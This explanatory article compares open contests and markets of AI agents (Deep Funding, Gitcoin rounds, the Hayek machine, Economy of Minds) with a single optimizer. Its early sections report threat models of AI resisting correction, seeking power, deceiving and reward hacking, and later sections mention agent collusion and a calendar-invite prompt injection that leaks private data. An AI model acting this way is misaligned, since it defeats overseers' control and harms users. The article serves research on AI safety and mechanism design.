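# Open competitions among AI agents as an alternative to a single optimizer

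## The proposal and the problem it is meant to solve

An open competition among AI agents is a contest or market that any AI system, or any person using one, can enter, and that rewards entries by a published rule. An AI agent is a program that takes actions towards a goal instead of only answering questions, and today it is usually built around a large language model. Some researchers hope that open competitions can provide the benefits of very capable AI without relying on a single optimizer, meaning one powerful system that chooses plans and carries them out in pursuit of its own goal.

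Much of the argument comes from two writers. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at the University of Oxford, proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that many separate AI services could do the work people usually imagine a single superintelligent agent doing. In February 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, asked whether AI could serve human goals through a competitive open market with no single AI at the centre. Drexler was mainly concerned with how to divide up the work, while Buterin was mainly concerned with who may take part and what rule determines their pay.

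### The worry about a single optimizer

A system can end up with the wrong goal in at least two ways, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes. In goal misspecification, the developers state a goal that has more than one reading, and the system pursues one they did not intend. The paper compares this to law, where people who would gain from a loophole work hard to find one. In goal misgeneralization, the developers may state the goal perfectly, but the system learns a different one that happens to produce the same behaviour throughout training and safety testing, so the difference shows only after release.

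Drexler's report discusses an example of the first kind from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. Someone tells a superintelligent system to cure cancer without harming the patient. The instruction doesn't rule out stealing resources, covering the land with robotic laboratories, or kidnapping people as test subjects. In a hospital or a drug company, such a plan would have to get past colleagues, funders and regulators. A single optimizer holds the goal, makes the plan and carries it out, so an error in the goal carries through to the action without any outsider having a chance to stop it.

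The problem gets worse if the system resists correction, and Bengio and colleagues think it might. Almost any goal gives a system some reason to keep itself running and to acquire power, since it achieves nothing once people switch it off. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that a lone optimizer is dangerous even if its developers did nearly everything right. If its alignment is slightly off, or the world moves away from the conditions of its training, there is no spare system, rival or independent check to limit the damage.

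For now, the case against a single optimizer rests more on the structural argument than on experiment. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, including self-preservation, strategic deception and reward hacking (getting the reward without doing the intended task). They asked whether each study measured the property it was about, covered that property's full scope, and would carry over to real use. No study did well on the last question. Their overall verdict was "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence, not a probability. Both studies of reward hacking found it, while the two studies of autonomous replication (a system copying itself without help) had conflicting results. The low grades mostly reflect artificial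 test settings, so they don't show that the systems are safe. The review is also a poor guide to the agents of late 2026, because the models it covers date from mid-2025 or earlier.

Most safety methods take a single system as given and try to make it good. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) includes training on human feedback, written constitutions for models and monitoring of a model's reasoning in this group. Drexler proposed organizing the work so that less depends on any one system being good.

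### Drexler's open agency

Drexler's 2019 report starts from the tasks people want AI to do, such as translating a text, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem. None of these requires every skill at once. Drexler therefore argued that a collection of AI services could do everything a general agent could, if it included a service that develops new services. He called this collection comprehensive AI services. Some of the services might be agents, but none would need an open-ended goal about the state of the world.

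Drexler argues that a collection of intelligent services, however large, need not be one big agent. He uses the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a result from economics about rational choice. By this theorem, an agent whose choices meet a few consistency conditions behaves as if it maximizes the expected value of some utility function, u. A translation program can trivially meet these conditions while pursuing no goal beyond translating the text. When n services each meet the conditions, the theorem gives them separate utility functions, u₁ to uₙ, but it gives no joint function U for the group, and there is no standard way to build one from the parts. Game theory adds that rational agents can get stuck in an outcome when another would leave some of them better off and none worse off, in which case the group is not maximizing any total that counts every member's gains. A more practical difference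 is that a client who faces several agents can show one agent's proposal to its competitor.

This establishes that a group of agents need not be a single optimizer, but not that a group will never become one. Drexler himself listed unintended agent-like behaviour among connected services as a subject for further study. He also said that the value of rival services as checks depends on their independence, which collusion would destroy. He expected people to keep making the strategic decisions. The need for speed may force them to hand over missile defence or financial trading, but a system that can make an excellent long-term decision can equally well offer people several excellent options. However, this is a forecast of how leaders will behave, and nothing in the design compels them to keep those decisions.

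In *The Open Agency Model*, a short essay from February 2023, Drexler applied the idea to language models. These models produce many different outputs on request, and their users discard most of them. He called an organization that works this way an "open agency" and contrasted it with the "unitary agent" in the classic worry about AI.

| | Unitary agent | Open agency |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Lie inside the agent and by default include seeking power | Come from outside, as prompts to a variety of models |
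| Plans | Form inside the agent, possibly unreadable and in effect secret | Appear as readable proposals, which independent evaluators help to compare and select |
| Actions | The agent acts itself, possibly against opposition | A variety of agents carry out limited tasks, step by step |
| Control | People face a powerful and possibly deceptive agent | Independent monitors report on results, and the plan changes accordingly |

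To develop a drug, for example, several models might each propose a research programme. Other models would look for flaws, estimate costs and compare the proposals, and people would use these assessments to choose one. Different agents would then run the experiments, each with a schedule and a budget, while others audit the results. A model with a bad goal could still hide something in its proposal to serve that goal, but the proposal would have to pass the other models' review, and different agents would carry it out.

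Drexler saw no need for an open agency in narrow tasks such as board games and driving, where a single agent may be both efficient and harmless. He also noted that the open agency describes roles, and that a single very capable model could in principle fill all of them. Separate roles therefore do not guarantee independent judgement, because if copies of one model propose, criticize and execute plans, a flaw in that model may pass through every stage. Readers of the essay immediately raised other doubts about speed, cost, and the pressure inside any such organization for a bigger budget.

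### Buterin's open market

The open agency does not settle who decides which models get to propose, or why the people who build them would supply good ones. An open competition provides a rule for choosing the models and a reward for supplying good ones. Buterin argued for this approach in his February 2025 essay, *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel*. People would supply a small amount of carefully considered judgement, and competing AIs would make the many decisions that follow from it.

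The easy alternative is to write a group's wishes into the instructions of one model and give that model the keys to the group's money and accounts. Buterin expected this to be good enough for many purposes. His objection was to using it as the governing mechanism of a long-lived institution, and it rests on a standard he had set out five years earlier. A mechanism, according to Buterin (2020), in *Credible Neutrality As A Guiding Principle*, is credibly neutral if people can easily see from its design that it does not favour or disfavour anyone in particular. The essay, which first appeared on the site Nakamoto, gives four rules for building one:

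1. Write no specific people or outcomes into the mechanism. A fixed reward for anyone who adds a block to a blockchain passes; a thousand coins for Bob, because he has written a lot of code, does not.
2. Publish the rules, and let the public verify that the mechanism follows them.
3. Keep it simple. With fifty interacting parameters a designer can probably find a setting that produces any result he likes, and with one or two he has little room.
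4. Change it rarely. Every change is a chance to help friends and hurt enemies, with fresh knowledge of who stands to gain.

Buterin argued in 2025 that a language model fails all four criteria. Its training leaves it with preferences about particular people and outcomes. Even if its developers publish its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, nobody can tell from them what it will favour. It is an extremely complex mechanism, and a better model replaces it within months.

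So he proposes a game with a simple public rule, in which the AIs are the players. Ordinary markets work in much the same way, since property law is fairly crude and the traders supply the intelligence. The rules don't specify a model, so an entrant may be an open model, a closed one, a swarm of agents or a person with an AI assistant, and a better model can enter when it comes out without any change to the rules.

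A later argument is that a single AI is easier to attack. In September 2025 Eito Miyamura, a co-founder of EdisonWatch, warned that a calendar invitation with hidden commands could trick ChatGPT into giving up a user's private data. According to The Daily Hodl (2025), Buterin responded that if one AI hands out funding, applicants will fill their material with "a jailbreak plus 'gimme all the money'". A jailbreak is text that gets a model to ignore its instructions. Buterin preferred an open market where anyone can contribute a model, outsiders can check the models, and a human jury evaluates them. This seems right, because a trick that works once on a single known model works every time, whereas a trick against a market has to work on many models and get past the jury. But the advantage shrinks if most entrants use the same model.

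Buterin has since kept the same division. In a post of 2 February 2026, which Crypto News Navigator reproduced, he predicted that most such mechanisms on blockchains would combine something like a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes, with a separate part where people set preferences without money at stake.

He also acknowledged that no mechanism is completely neutral, and that one can be credibly neutral and still terrible, as critics say of patents. One of his examples raises a harder problem for contests, which can treat every entrant alike and still leave the choice of aim entirely to whoever pays. In that example, a government decides that curing cancer is important and appoints a committee to distribute $1 billion for it, which is not credibly neutral. A public prize for a cure would remove the committee's power to pick favourites among the researchers, but it would still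 rest on the decision that cancer matters more than something else.

### Contests, markets and their parts

Suppose a café owner holds a contest to find a new cake that her regulars will keep ordering. Finding that cake is the aim. She is the sponsor, since she sets the task, writes the rules and puts up the $200 prize. Everyone who brings a cake is an entrant. The judges are three customers who take one bite of each cake and mark it out of ten, and the average mark is the score. The score is a proxy for the aim, so the winning cake may not be one that regulars keep ordering. For example, a cake with far too much sugar may win on one bite even though nobody wants a second slice. In competitions among AI agents, the entrant is a system, or a person with a system, and the judge may be a person, a jury, a program or another model.

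The café owner has run a contest, in which entrants finish their work and the sponsor rewards the best of it. She could instead have run a market by auctioning the use of her kitchen each morning. The baker who expected the highest sales would bid the most, pay his bid, bake, and keep the takings. A baker who overestimated his sales would lose money and soon stop bidding. Agents in an AI market can bid in the same way for the right to take the next step in a task.

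The difference matters for safety because a contest leaves time to inspect a submission before anyone uses it, while an agent selected by a market may act at once. For this reason, Tomašev and colleagues, who favour markets of agents, would insulate these markets from the open internet and the real financial system, and have people verify outputs that could affect the outside world.

### Two tests

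To count as an alternative to a single optimizer, an open competition must meet two requirements, the first of which is to match the capability of one strong system. Drexler settled this by definition, since his term "comprehensive" covers whatever "general" covers in artificial general intelligence. Tomašev and colleagues give an economic reason to expect it, which is that a frontier model costs too much for most tasks, so cheaper specialists can win the work. Neither argument shows that a particular contest will do as well as one strong system with the same total budget, including the cost of losing entries and judging. If it does much worse, somebody will have good reason to build the single system.

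The competition also has to leave no single system in control. Rivalry may help with this. Thompson (2025) argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that even superintelligent AIs bent on acquisition would hold back from taking everything if people could flee to a rival, and that people would fare worse under a monopolist. But this works only if no system far outgrows its rivals. Buterin pointed out on the 80,000 Hours podcast that when all AIs grow exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, while with faster-than-exponential growth a small lead widens. Suppose each system's capability grows at a rate proportional to its square, and one system starts twice as capable as another. By the time the leader has doubled its capability, it is three times as capable as the other.

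A dominant entrant is the easiest failure of this kind to spot. The selection rule may also end up determining the outcome because every entrant optimizes against it, or the sponsor may keep control by being able to change the aim at will. The second test therefore has to cover the rule and the sponsor as well as the entrants.

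## How a contest turns a few human judgements into many decisions

In his 2025 essay, Buterin described a method called distilled human judgement, in which a jury answers a few questions and AIs compete to answer all of them as the jury would. It suits problems where people can judge any single case well but have far too many to judge. Funding for open-source software is one such problem. The programs that run the Ethereum network use thousands of smaller programs written by other people, and a donor who wants to support all of this work has to decide how to divide the money. Buterin started a project called Deep Funding to try the method. Deep Funding's *Dependency Graph* lists 31 main repositories (a repository holds one project's code), 5,024 others that they use, and 14,927 links between them. Each link needs a number for how much of one project's credit belongs to another.

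The method has five steps:

1. The sponsor publishes every question, which for Deep Funding meant all 14,927 links.
2. Jurors answer a small number of them. They look at two projects at a time and say which deserves more credit, and how many times more.
3. Entrants answer every question by whatever means they like. They don't know which ones the jury has answered, so they can't safely neglect any.
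4. A program compares each entry with the jury's answers.
5. The program finds the mixture of entries that comes closest to the jury. The mixture's answers to all the questions are the final result.

An entrant wins by predicting the jury's judgements, even if those judgements are wrong about the software. The jury feedback in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, the discussion thread for the first contest, includes one juror's criticism that an entry tried to do better than the jurors when the task was to imitate them. If most jurors overrate famous projects, the winning entry will probably overrate them too.

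### The scoring rule

Suppose a juror says that project B deserves r times as much as project A, and an entrant gives them the shares w_A and w_B. The entrant's error on this comparison is

(ln(w_B / w_A) − ln r)²

and the program averages this over all the jury's comparisons. Logarithms make the rule treat ratios evenly. If the juror says 4, an entrant who says 2 and an entrant who says 8 are both wrong by a factor of two, and both have an error of (ln 2)², or about 0.48.

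Squaring the errors makes large gaps count much more heavily. One juror rated Solidity, the main programming language for Ethereum, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing code in it. An entrant who put the ratio at 10 would have an error of about 21 on this comparison, as much as from being wrong by a factor of two on 44 comparisons. Allan Niemerg reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that Solidity ended up with about 25% of the funding once this vote was combined with all the others. Nobody knows if the juror wanted that, because the voting page didn't show jurors the effect of their answers.

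A common remedy is the Huber loss, which squares small gaps but counts large ones only in proportion to their size. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, in *Deep Funding*, kept squared error for the contest and chose the Huber loss for a prediction market that used the same jury. David Gasquez, a contestant, writes in his notes on the project, also titled *Deep Funding*, that the formula has a very large effect on what both the entrants and the projects receive. In the pilot, the Huber version gave 30% to the repository for Ethereum's improvement proposals, a share that jurors did not find reasonable. The choice of formula can therefore shift a good deal of money even if every vote stays the same.

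### A share of the prize for a share of the mixture

Each entrant receives a share of the prize equal to its weight in the best-fitting mixture. Suppose again that the jury says B deserves 4 times as much as A, and that there are two entries.

| | Share for A | Share for B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First entry | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Second entry | 1/9 | 8/9 | 8 |
| Mixture: 0.4 of the first, 0.6 of the second | 1/5 | 4/5 | 4 |

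The program adds 0.4 × 1/3 and 0.6 × 1/9 to get the mixture's share for A, which is 1/5. The remaining 4/5 goes to B, so the ratio of B's share to A's is exactly 4 and the error is zero. A prize of $1,000 would split into $400 and $600.

Each entry has an error of 0.48 on its own, but the second earns 50% more than the first because the program averages the shares. If it averaged the logarithms of the ratios, equal weights would give a ratio of 4 and the prize would split evenly. So an entrant's pay depends on the other entries and the sponsor's choice of averaging method, as well as on accuracy.

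Suppose the second entrant submits the same answers again under another name. The program can divide the weight of 0.6 between the two copies in any way without changing the mixture, so the entrant still earns $600 in total. But a rival who copied the entry could take part of the $600, because the rule doesn't determine which copy gets the weight. The organizers made such copying harder by letting entrants publish their methods after the deadline, as the opening post of *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* explains.

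A slightly altered copy can do better. Suppose a rival changes the second entry to 1/8 for A and 7/8 for B, a ratio of 7. A mixture of 0.36 of the first entry and 0.64 of the altered copy also gives exactly 4, so the copy earns $640 and the original earns nothing. With a single comparison, the two mixtures tie under the rule. With hundreds of comparisons, there will usually be one best mixture, and a small change that happens to move the copy closer to the jury's judgements can leave the original with nothing.

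Entrants can use the same trick with their own entries by submitting twenty variants, which gives them twenty chances to match the jury's quirks. Yeung and colleagues describe this incentive in the contest, where builders could submit several models and collect a prize for whichever was accurate. It was one of their reasons for moving to markets.

### Futarchy and paid challenges

Buterin's essay also discusses futarchy, a form of government that the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 2000. People vote on the goal and then bet on what will achieve it. Suppose a town votes for more bus passengers and is considering halving the fare. It opens one market on next year's passenger numbers if it halves the fare and another on the numbers if it doesn't. If the prices imply 1.2 million passengers with the lower fare and 1 million without it, the town halves the fare. It refunds all bets in the second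 market, and a year later it settles the first by counting passengers.

Unlike futarchy, distilled human judgement doesn't need a measurable goal, only a jury's opinion. Both methods need many people or machines to study small questions. Hardly anyone will spend an evening studying one bus route for a chance of winning $5, but an AI agent might do it for a few cents.

However, a conditional price can mislead, because traders are forecasting what will happen if the town halves the fare, which is not quite the same as what the cut would cause. If they expect the town to make the cut only in a bad year for buses, the price for the lower fare will imply few passengers even if the cut would attract more.

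Yeung and colleagues combined the two ideas in a market where traders bet on how a jury would judge a project if asked. Each project has a token that pays out according to the share the jury gives the project. A trader who expects a higher share than the price implies can buy the token, which pushes the price up, and the prices serve as the answers. In markets where the jury evaluates only some projects, a bet counts only if the jury evaluates that project. If the jury picks projects at random and traders don't know which, they have to price every project as if it might be picked.

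The designers hoped that keeping the jurors' names secret would stop traders from betting on the jurors' biases, so that prices would be closer to each project's true value. But secrecy only hides the biases of individual jurors. Traders can still guess the biases that jurors share, such as Ethereum experts favouring projects they have heard of.

The design also lets anyone who thinks a price is wrong pay to have the jury evaluate the item, and they can make money by betting against the price first. One of the GG24 markets described below is on how much of a project's credit should stay with the project rather than pass to the software it uses. An UP token pays more when more credit stays, and a DOWN token pays the rest of the dollar. Suppose a project has pushed its own UP token to 95 cents, and a trader buys 1,000 DOWN tokens at 5 cents and calls for the jury. If the jury decides that 80%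 should stay, each DOWN token pays 20 cents. The trader makes $150, less the jury's fee, and the project loses 15 cents on every token it bought at 95.

Yeung and colleagues expected few paid evaluations because the threat of one should deter cheating. But a challenge is worthwhile only if the profit exceeds the fee, so small items get little protection. Challenges also make the selection of items less random. Once people can send suspicious items to the jury, a price is a forecast of the jury's answer for items someone found worth challenging, which may be lower than its answer for items in general.

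### The first Deep Funding contest

Deep Funding began with a practice round on past grants. evalscience's *DeepFunding Mini-Contest* used 3,410 comparisons between 245 repositories and kept 1,023 of them for testing. It drew 15 submissions for $20,000 in prizes, according to the project's own page on Karma, a site where projects report their progress. In the full contest, the best model was to divide $170,000 among about 5,000 repositories. For this original version, kronosapiens (2025), a volunteer on the project, counted 611 votes from 51 jurors between December 2024 and March 2025.

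The contest that produced a winner was much smaller. Entrants estimated the relative value of 45 repositories to Ethereum, and about 40 jurors supplied some 630 comparisons. The operators of a later round counted 30 entries, whereas Deep Funding's own page gives a figure of more than 12,000 participants, which may include everyone who signed up. The organizers split a $30,000 prize pool among the leaders of the provisional ranking, the entries with a share in the mixture and the five best written explanations, which won $2,000 each. They also set aside $20,000 for people who improved the contest's design.

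Gasquez's entry eventually supplied the funding weights. *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* explains that he had nine language models make 612 comparisons between the repositories, then fitted weights to their answers with the formula that the contest applied to the jurors' answers. The entry led the public ranking for most of the contest without using any of the jury's data, and adding the jury's comparisons did not improve its score in that ranking.

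He also found that a much simpler method, fitting the weights directly to the organizers' published comparisons without AI, did nearly as well and would have earned a place in the top three. Another contestant, duemelin, did this with 374 comparisons, and the lowest average squared error he could reach on them was 4.22. Its square root is about 2.05 on the logarithmic scale, or an error of nearly a factor of eight. A few extreme votes inflate this number, but it still means that no single set of weights could agree closely with all the jurors, because they disagreed with one another.

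The results announcement lists the write-up prizes but no error for the winning model. Duemelin reports a final leaderboard score of 0.004, which is far too low to be the kind of error he gives for his own fit. It may be his share of the mixture.

The contest was also a weak test of the main promise of extending a few judgements to many cases. With 630 comparisons among 45 repositories, each repository appeared in 28 comparisons on average. Direct fitting works well under these conditions but is useless for a repository that no juror has seen; Gasquez noted that it "doesn't generalize at all". His language models can assess new repositories, but the contest did not test how well they would assess thousands of obscure ones.

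The organizers ultimately used the winning model's weights alone, not a mixture, to divide donations made through Drips' *Ethereum Deep Funding*, a page where anyone can give to the 45 repositories. In November 2025 the page showed one gift of 5 USDC (about $5) and one of 5 CRV, another token. It is unclear whether the $170,000 was ever paid out. Owocki (2026) says in *Deep Funding* that the pilot allocated it, but the operators of the GG24 round describe their own round as the first to distribute money by this method, so the $170,000 may have been only a commitment.

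The organizers also broke one of Buterin's rules for a neutral mechanism, that it should rarely change. Omniacs.DAO, a team that came sixth, complained in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* that the data, objectives, jurors, scoring and deadlines had all changed during the contest. Such changes are forgivable in an experiment, but less so once large sums are at stake.

### Forecasting the GG23 grants

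Gitcoin, an organization that runs regular funding rounds for open-source projects, tried a simpler task in spring 2025. Entrants had 36 hours, between the end of applications and the start of public donations, to predict how $1.5 million in its 23rd round, GG23, would be divided. *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* counts 11 valid models. Gitcoin and the Ethereum Foundation each paid half of the prize money, which was split into prizes of $5,000, $3,000 and $2,000.

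The three winning models had root-mean-square errors of 0.016, 0.0173 and 0.018 when predicting funding. If these errors are in shares of the whole pool, the best model typically missed by 1.6 percentage points, or about $24,000. Random guessing would have had an error of about 0.04, and the weakest entry had an error of 0.034. The winning models relied mostly on XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees. The most useful data included a project's number of contributors and how much each had given in earlier rounds.

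This is good evidence that fairly ordinary models can forecast a grant round at short notice. But random guessing is easy to beat, and a fairer comparison would be with a forecast that repeats each project's share from the last round. The models also predicted where the money would go rather than where it would do the most good. An accurate forecast would give a large share to a project that is popular every year but accomplishes little.

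The predictions did not change any grants, because the $1.5 million was distributed through the round's ordinary process. Gitcoin suggested using such forecasts to spot manipulation, for example when a project receives far more than any model predicted, or as a substitute if false identities corrupt the vote. It also suggested that funders could choose from several competing lists. According to the retrospective, nobody had worked out how to stop operators from choosing the list that most favors their friends. This is a serious gap, because a sponsor who sees all the results before choosing among them has about as much power as a committee.

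Buterin later praised Deep Funding for rewarding merit and leaving people in control, according to Live Bitcoin News. He also criticized it for assuming that a large community would agree to put its money into a single mechanism, which he thought unrealistic in the current state of crypto governance.

### GG24 and the move to staked money

The organizers had already run a prediction market alongside the first contest, using the same jury data. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, an update by the operators of Gitcoin's next round, reports that traders put more than $10,000 behind their predictions. Of ten model builders who received money to trade with, five made a profit and three made a small loss. The operators supplied about $44,000 so traders would always have someone to trade with, and got back about $38,000. They regard the $6,000 loss as the price of the information.

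GG24 is to divide $350,000 according to market prices. Traders can bet on only the projects they know about, whereas the contest required every entrant to submit a full set of weights. They gain nothing by opening extra accounts, since $100 spread over ten accounts is still $100 at risk. But influence grows with the size of the stake, so a builder with an excellent model and no savings has little effect. To offset this, Seer, the company that runs the market, lends money to builders who perform well. The builders keep any profit, and if they lose money, they return only what is left.

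Three sets of prices determine each payment. The first sets each main repository's share of the pool, the second sets how much of that share the repository keeps, and the third divides the rest among its dependencies, the software it uses. If the market gives go-ethereum, a program that many Ethereum computers run, a weight of 0.1, it starts with $35,000. If it keeps 80% of the credit, it receives $28,000 and its dependencies share the remaining $7,000.

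The winning model from the first contest had an unusually large role in this round. It picked 80 of 201 new repositories, and the operators removed 27 of those 80 by hand because they were inactive or were apps, not infrastructure. The operators then added 44 repositories from the trial and Deep Funding's own repository, for a total of 98. The same model set the starting prices for all of them. Three people, one of them an operator of the round, decide which of the jurors' judgements will count when the market settles. An evaluator's judgement can also override the market if manipulation is suspected or volatility is high, according to Gitcoin's *About This Round*.

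A parallel contest for models offered $10,000 for write-ups, according to the opening post of *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*. By its later stages, the contest used a new scoring rule, the sum of the absolute gaps between an entrant's weights and the jury's. Half of this sum is the fraction of the money that would go to the wrong projects. In a later post there, an entrant called i-anasop reported a score of 0.477 in his own tests, so his model would have misplaced about 24% of the money by the jury's standard. The project had set out to find value by following dependencies, but he found that a repository's importance in the dependency network had almost no relation to the value the jury gave it (a correlation of −0.13). Jurors preferred finished programs and technical specifications, which other code seldom depends on.

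The round was still open when the operators posted their update, and was due to end when GG25, the following round, closed. They had about 500 evaluations from 50 people but only $1,500 in trades. With so little trading, the starting prices may decide much of the outcome. Those for the 98 main repositories came from the winning contest model, and those for their dependencies came from a separate AI system that Niemerg built. The operators also acknowledge that the amount they supply for trading influences the result too much, because prices hardly move when it is large and swing wildly when it is very small. Gasquez adds that the first trader to correct an obvious mistake takes the profit, so entering early can matter more than having a good model.

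A project may also find it worth losing money in the market to raise its grant. In the go-ethereum example, pushing the price from 80% to 100% just before the close would bring the project another $7,000. If it loses less than $7,000 on those trades and no evaluator steps in, the project gains overall. Gasquez lists such last-minute trading among the open problems. A bigger market would make this tactic more expensive, since other traders would have more money ready to bet against the project.

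## Markets in which agents bid for the next step of a task

Traders in the Deep Funding markets bet on a jury's answers, but AI agents can also buy and sell the work itself. They can hold an auction before each step of a task, such as answering a financial question, so no planner assigns the work. The winner does its step, then sells the unfinished task to the highest bidder for the next one. Eric Baum, a computer scientist at the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, developed such a market in the 1990s with very small programs, and several groups revived the idea in 2026 with language models.

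### The Hayek machine

*Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (Baum, 1996) describes the Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices bring together knowledge no central authority could collect. Baum found that the price of the right to act came to estimate the reward that would follow. The agent with the highest estimate then won the auction, and a new agent could enter the market only if it was better than its direct competitors.

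*Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a later version in full. Each agent is a short program with some money. Before each step, it simulates its own actions, estimates the value of the result, and bids that amount, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder pays the previous winner and acts. It then collects any reward, plus the winning bid in the next auction. An agent therefore profits if it leaves the problem in a state that another agent will pay more for. Rich agents create mutated copies of themselves and give them starting capital, while agents that lose money disappear.

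The main test was a puzzle in which the Hayek machine had to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving one block at a time between three other stacks, with no reward until the copy was complete. Starting from random code, it learned to solve almost 90% of puzzles with stacks of 200 blocks, while other learning methods solved stacks of eight blocks at most. Both results relied on a function, written by the researchers, that counts how many blocks are correct, but the Hayek machine could handle stacks of about 50 without it. Its agents had divided up the work, with a few removing wrong blocks, about a thousand competing to add correct ones, and others declaring the job finished. On Rubik's cube, the machine learned to solve about half the cube and then stopped improving.

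Baum and Durdanovic attributed the success to a few rules, partly based on work that Drexler had published with Mark Miller in 1988. Everything must have an owner, trades must be voluntary, and whatever one agent pays, another must receive. When the researchers deliberately broke the rules in a way that let agents create money, the agents learned to do that instead of solving puzzles. In another experiment, a lottery chose the winning bid, with the best odds going to the highest bidder, and the system never got past six blocks. A market of this kind is therefore quite fragile, because a small mistake in the payment rule affects what every agent learns.

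### How Economy of Minds works

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, replaced Baum's small programs with prompts for a language model. An agent consists of two prompts, a bid that never changes, and a balance of virtual money. One prompt determines when the agent should act, and the other tells it what to do. All the agents run on one frozen base model, meaning that training never changes the model itself, only the prompts. Training works as follows:

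1. **Eligibility:** Each agent looks at the current state of the task and answers yes or no to whether it should act.
2. **Auction:** The highest bidder among the agents that answered yes takes the next step.
3. **Payment:** The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The first winner pays the house, so that money leaves the market.
4. **Reward:** The agent that completes the task collects the reward.
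5. **Rent:** From time to time every agent pays a fixed sum, which gradually bankrupts agents that never do anything useful.
6. **Bankruptcy:** The system deletes agents that run out of money.
7. **Replacement:** The system creates new agents by making small changes to the prompts of the richest agent, or by rewriting a failed agent's prompts to correct its mistakes.
8. **Newcomers:** The first time a new agent is eligible, it bids slightly more than its highest competitor. It therefore wins at least one auction, and it keeps the same bid from then on.

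Suppose three agents act in turn, with bids of 2, 3 and 4, and the last one earns a reward of 10.

| Agent | Pays | Receives | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 to the house | 3 from the second agent | 1 |
| Second | 3 to the first agent | 4 from the third agent | 1 |
| Third | 4 to the second agent | 10 as the reward | 6 |

The agents gain 8 in total and the house gets 2, which adds up to the reward of 10. If the task fails, the first two agents still gain 1 each, but the third loses 4. Ignoring rent, the third agent can survive in the long run only if it succeeds more than 40% of the time. The other two suffer later if their work is bad, because agents that pay 4 for it go bankrupt.

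The third agent is unlikely to keep gaining 6. A newcomer that does the same work can bid 4.1, take its place and gain 5.9, which raises the second agent's gain to 1.1. As more newcomers arrive, the final bid rises towards 10 and more of the reward goes to the earlier agents. Qi and colleagues prove that the highest surviving bid ends up just below the value of the best available agent, and that the gap is no larger than the most a newcomer can add to the highest bid. The proof assumes that the same situations keep coming up and that nearly ideal newcomers keep arriving. Training runs of 30 to 100 tasks are probably too short to meet these conditions.

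The newcomer rule is harmless in the experiment, since the system creates all the agents. In an open market, it would give every stranger a guaranteed turn, and anyone could get as many turns as they liked by opening new accounts. Bankruptcy doesn't fully solve collusion. Qi and colleagues show that a colluding group can survive, and even become a monopoly, as long as the group as a whole doesn't lose money.

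### Results on five tasks

The researchers limited each agent. In the mathematics test, for example, each agent specialized in planning, carrying out or checking a step, and could write only about 128 tokens (roughly a hundred words) at a time. In the financial test, each agent had only one of the four research tools. The main comparison was with "complete" agents, which had every tool and could attempt the whole task. Most of the complete agents used ReAct, a standard method in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools.

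| Task | Economy of Minds | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH), Llama-3.1-8B | 57.0% correct | Complete agent 51.9% |
| The same, Gemma-2-9B | 45.1% correct | Complete agent 44.3% |
| Questions about company filings | 60.0% correct | Complete agent 45.0%; debating agents 50.0%; GEA 50.0% |
| Open-ended science questions | 8.5% on average, 20.0% at best | GEA 1.8% on average, 5.0% at best |
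| Chip design: energy use times delay, lower is better | 39.3 | Complete agent 43.1; DOSA 80.2 |
| Cost of moving data between clouds, lower is better | 673 on average, 657 at best | OpenEvolve 930; best of 30 attempts without a market 999 |

GEA is a system of complete agents that improve by sharing their experience, DOSA is a chip-design method that doesn't use a language model, and OpenEvolve improves a program by repeatedly rewriting it.

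People usually quote the mathematics result. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), an article from Harvard's Kempner Institute, compares the market's 57% with the 51.9% scored by a complete single agent. But in the paper's table of ablations (tests that remove or change one part of a system), 57.0% is the best run and the mean is 43.9%, eight percentage points below the single agent. The 51.9% is also an officially reported figure for the model, not the best of several runs by the same researchers. The market greatly improved the limited agents, which started at 15.9%, but on average it didn't make up for their limits.

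The financial and scientific tests had only 20 questions each, so a lead of 60% to 50% is a difference of two questions. The best science run got four questions right, while GEA's best run got one. The result for moving data is more convincing, because even the average of three attempts was 28% cheaper than OpenEvolve's result. In chip design, the market beat a complete agent using the same base model by about 9%.

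The ablations also raise doubts about how much the auction contributes. On the financial questions, the full system averaged 52.5%, compared with 48.0% without the auction. The average fell to 33.5% when the system stopped copying rich agents, and to 26.0% when it stopped correcting failed ones. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from rewriting prompts after success and failure. The payments may still matter, since they determine which agents are rich enough to copy. On the mathematics problems, large changes to the rent or the reward lowered the average by two to five points.

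None of this shows that a market uses computing power better than a single agent, or that Economy of Minds can match one strong system. According to John, the team still plans to compare, on equal budgets, a larger group of agents with a stronger model and with a single model that gets more computation per problem.

### Which agents end up doing the work

Qi and colleagues also added a generalist with all four tools to the financial market to see whether it would take over. It multiplied briefly, then shrank back to a single agent while the specialists grew to between five and eight of each main type. They concluded that a specialist with precise instructions can beat a generalist that has to prepare for everything. This is encouraging, but the generalist ran on the same base model as its competitors, so it had more tools without being more intelligent. The experiment didn't test a much more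 capable entrant, which is the concern with a single optimizer.

In the science test, success was more concentrated. Descendants of one agent, whose job was to carry out the reasoning, were responsible for nine of the eleven successful training tasks. Their prompts gradually gained instructions to compare the number of equations with the number of unknowns, look for symmetries and substitute the answer back into the original equations.

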